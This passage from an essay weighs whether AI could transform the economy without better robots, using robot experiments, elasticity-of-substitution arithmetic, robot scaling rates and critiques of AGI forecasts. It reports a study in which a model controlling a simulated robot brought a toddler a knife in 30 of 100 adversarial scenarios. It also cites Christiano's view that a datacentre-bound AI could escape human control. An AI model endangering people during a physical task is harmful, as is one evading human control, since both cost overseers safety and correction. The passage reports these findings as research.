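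This argument depends on the AI system being able to do all remote work. A system might do 95% of it and still be weak at exactly the spatial and real-time skills that a robot needs. A robot also can't undo a mistake like dropping a glass, the way an animator can redo a bad frame.

There is some direct evidence that progress in general-purpose models carries over to robots. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. It got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working without help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on every task the teams had completed. Much of the work it did faster was programming, and Ilie and colleagues say that LLMs have not solved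 robotics.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than specialised robot models, although it wasn't designed for robotics. If that result generalises, the second step may need less robot data than most roboticists assumed. The paper's own experiments are less encouraging. Five Claude models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of an everyday situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

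The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home. But text alone did not reveal that a model would give a toddler a knife even though it can identify this as unsafe, which is the kind of problem the physical-work claim predicts. Like Opus 4.1's trouble with the robot dog, the problem could also disappear with the next model.

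Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining limitations, such as needing far more data than a person, to "melt away" once AI does the research. That is possible, and it would answer LeCun's complaint about how slowly machines learn to drive, but it is the least tested part of the fast route. Past predictions about robots are a reason to be careful. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

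### What free desk work would be worth

If AI did all on-screen work for free but robots did not improve, the economy would probably not grow enormously, judging by simple arithmetic.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, 40 work at screens and 60 do physical work, and each product needs both kinds of work in that proportion. If AI takes over the screen work and the 40 retrain for physical work, 100 people do the work that 60 did, so output rises to 100/60, or about 1.67 times what it was. Output can't rise further, however capable the AI becomes, until people or machines do more physical work.

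At 2% growth a year, output takes 26 years to rise 1.67 times. The same rise in five years would be an extraordinary boom, but well short of the industrial revolution. Other estimates of the shares don't change the result much. Erdil cites a finding that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. If the other 54% sets the limit, output rises 1.85 times. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on an Anthropic study. If AI could do everything else, including teaching and persuading, output would rise 2.2 times.

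The assumption of fixed proportions matters much more. Better planning can replace some physical work, for instance when software finds a plumber a route with less driving, or when an engineer designs a house that takes fewer hours to build. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If screen work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use σ% more of it relative to physical work. A standard formula for output is

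Y = (0.4 × S^ρ + 0.6 × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where S and P are the amounts of screen work and physical work, both set at 1 today. After everyone moves to physical work, P is 1.67. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and a hundredfold increase in screen work gives Y = 1/(0.4/100 + 0.6/1.67), which is about 2.7.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times as much screen work | Output with unlimited screen work |
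|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 8.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 23 | no limit |

For any σ below 1, the limit is 1.67 raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), so it rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Someone who thinks σ is 0.5 and someone who thinks it is 1 will therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can transform the economy without robots. Nobody has measured σ for a change as large as a hundredfold. It is probably low at first, because firms can't quickly reorganise work on a building site, and higher after they have had years to redesign what they make.

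The calculation also holds technology fixed, although many people expect AI to improve science. It measures only output, although Karnofsky's definition allows for a transition caused by surveillance or weapons. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If he is right, the most drastic transformation wouldn't have to wait for robots. But he is judging a system nobody has built, and it would still need people or machines to carry out its decisions.

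Narayanan (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The fixed-proportion economy is one way he could be right, because everyone in it still has a job after AI has taken over all desk work.

### People as the hands of AI

Before robots are good enough, AI could direct human workers, perhaps through an earpiece and a camera, much as a person talked π0.7 through using the air fryer. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) makes this the first of three stages, followed by autonomous robot factories and then nanotechnology.

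They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better management would triple what organisations produce, and the number of manual workers would double as people left desk jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10.

The last factor is close to the 1.67 of the simple calculation. The other two assume that intelligence substitutes well for physical labour, and they are guesses. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note. If better management raised output by half instead of tripling it, the total would be 6. If all three factors were 1.5, it would be 3.4. Even that would be a large change, and it would need no robots. But AI can't practise for a novice, so a trainee electrician who hears exactly what to do will still be clumsier and slower than one with ten years' practice.

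### From a million robots to a billion

A billion robots would add substantially to the world's supply of physical labour. At a fifth of human speed, which is within the range of today's household robots, a robot working all 168 hours of the week would do about 34 hours of human work, slightly less than a full-time job.

Growing from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take five years if the number doubled every six months, or thirty years if it doubled every three years.

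| Doubling time | Years from a million to a billion |
|---|---|
| Three years | 30 |
| One year | 10 |
| Six months | 5 |
| Three years at first, then 20% shorter each time | 13 |
| One year at first, then 20% shorter each time | 4.5 |

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average across types of robot, though the rate varies widely between them. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. Their supply limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but says output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

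Davidson and Hadshar think that robot factories run by AI could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology, and faster later. Binder gets a similar figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He added the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. Physical output would double about every year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption and other uses instead of growth.

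Today's economy grows far more slowly than a fully automated one would, partly because it is short of workers. A second factory is of little use with nobody to staff it, so most output is consumed rather than reinvested. If factories could also make workers, their owners would reinvest much more. The arithmetic is sound if machines can do all the work, but that is an assumption.

Binder expects total output to double yearly eventually, but the first doubling would take several years because there are so few autonomous robots and machine tools to start from. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If some jobs still needed people, workers freed from the others could do them. With one task in 20 left for people, output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

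This is the same calculation as before, with 1/0.05 = 20 in place of 1/0.6 = 1.67. Binder and the sceptics can therefore agree about the economics, because their disagreement is about how much of the work will be left for people.

The best current measurement, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which make up 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Together, robots and LLMs could at least partly handle about 80% of job tasks by working time. If they did all of that work at no cost and the remaining 20% were indispensable, output could rise fivefold.

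Robots cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Anthropic calculates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices keep falling at their past rate, which 최 puts at about 3% a year. In 최's example, a robot can weld, but a system that could also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the work would cost about five times as much as a person.

In Binder's own example, by contrast, a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At a fifth of human speed it would take seven months, which is still an excellent investment. The two sets of figures are compatible because Binder assumes a robot that AI can put to any job, while Anthropic priced the robots that firms can buy now. The 40-year figure is a fair forecast if AI does nothing to make robots cheaper or more adaptable. It can't refute the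 fast route, which is the prediction that AI will change robots in this way.

Some readers thought Davidson and Hadshar were too cautious. One LessWrong commenter on *The industrial explosion* noted that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and suggested growing biological robots that would then build ordinary factories. Fruit flies show that rapid copying is physically possible, but nobody knows how to make them build factories, so they don't help us estimate when the first billion robots will be built.

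### Multiplying the steps

A natural way to forecast the fast route is to multiply the probabilities that each step will succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms in time, 40% that AI would learn faster than people do, 16% that it would be cheap enough to run, 60% that companies would produce cheap, capable robots in quantity, and 46% that chip and power production would grow enough. The product of these five is about 1%. Five more factors, for avoiding setbacks such as war and regulation, reduced the result to 0.4%.

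"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 0.4% chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by that date. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI sets a much lower bar, which a system could meet by speeding up science. So even if 0.4% is right for the paper's target, the chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense could be far higher.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes all the earlier steps have succeeded. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* asked what the 60% probability for algorithms covered, since the evidence for it already seemed to include many of the things that can go wrong in complicated projects. If so, the later factors counted some of those failures again.

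Success at one step can also make the next much easier. If each of the next four steps had an 80% chance given the right algorithms, and the other factors stayed the same, the overall probability would be about 9%, more than 20 times the original estimate. A reply in the same discussion defends the original figures by pointing out that an AGI can't help build the chips needed to train it, so only earlier, weaker systems could help. This is a good answer for training chips but a poor one for robots, because AI could help design robots after it had been trained.

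Doubts about robots also account for little of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pessimism. If they had been certain that companies would produce cheap, capable robots, their estimate would have risen only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The cost of running the AI lowered their estimate far more.
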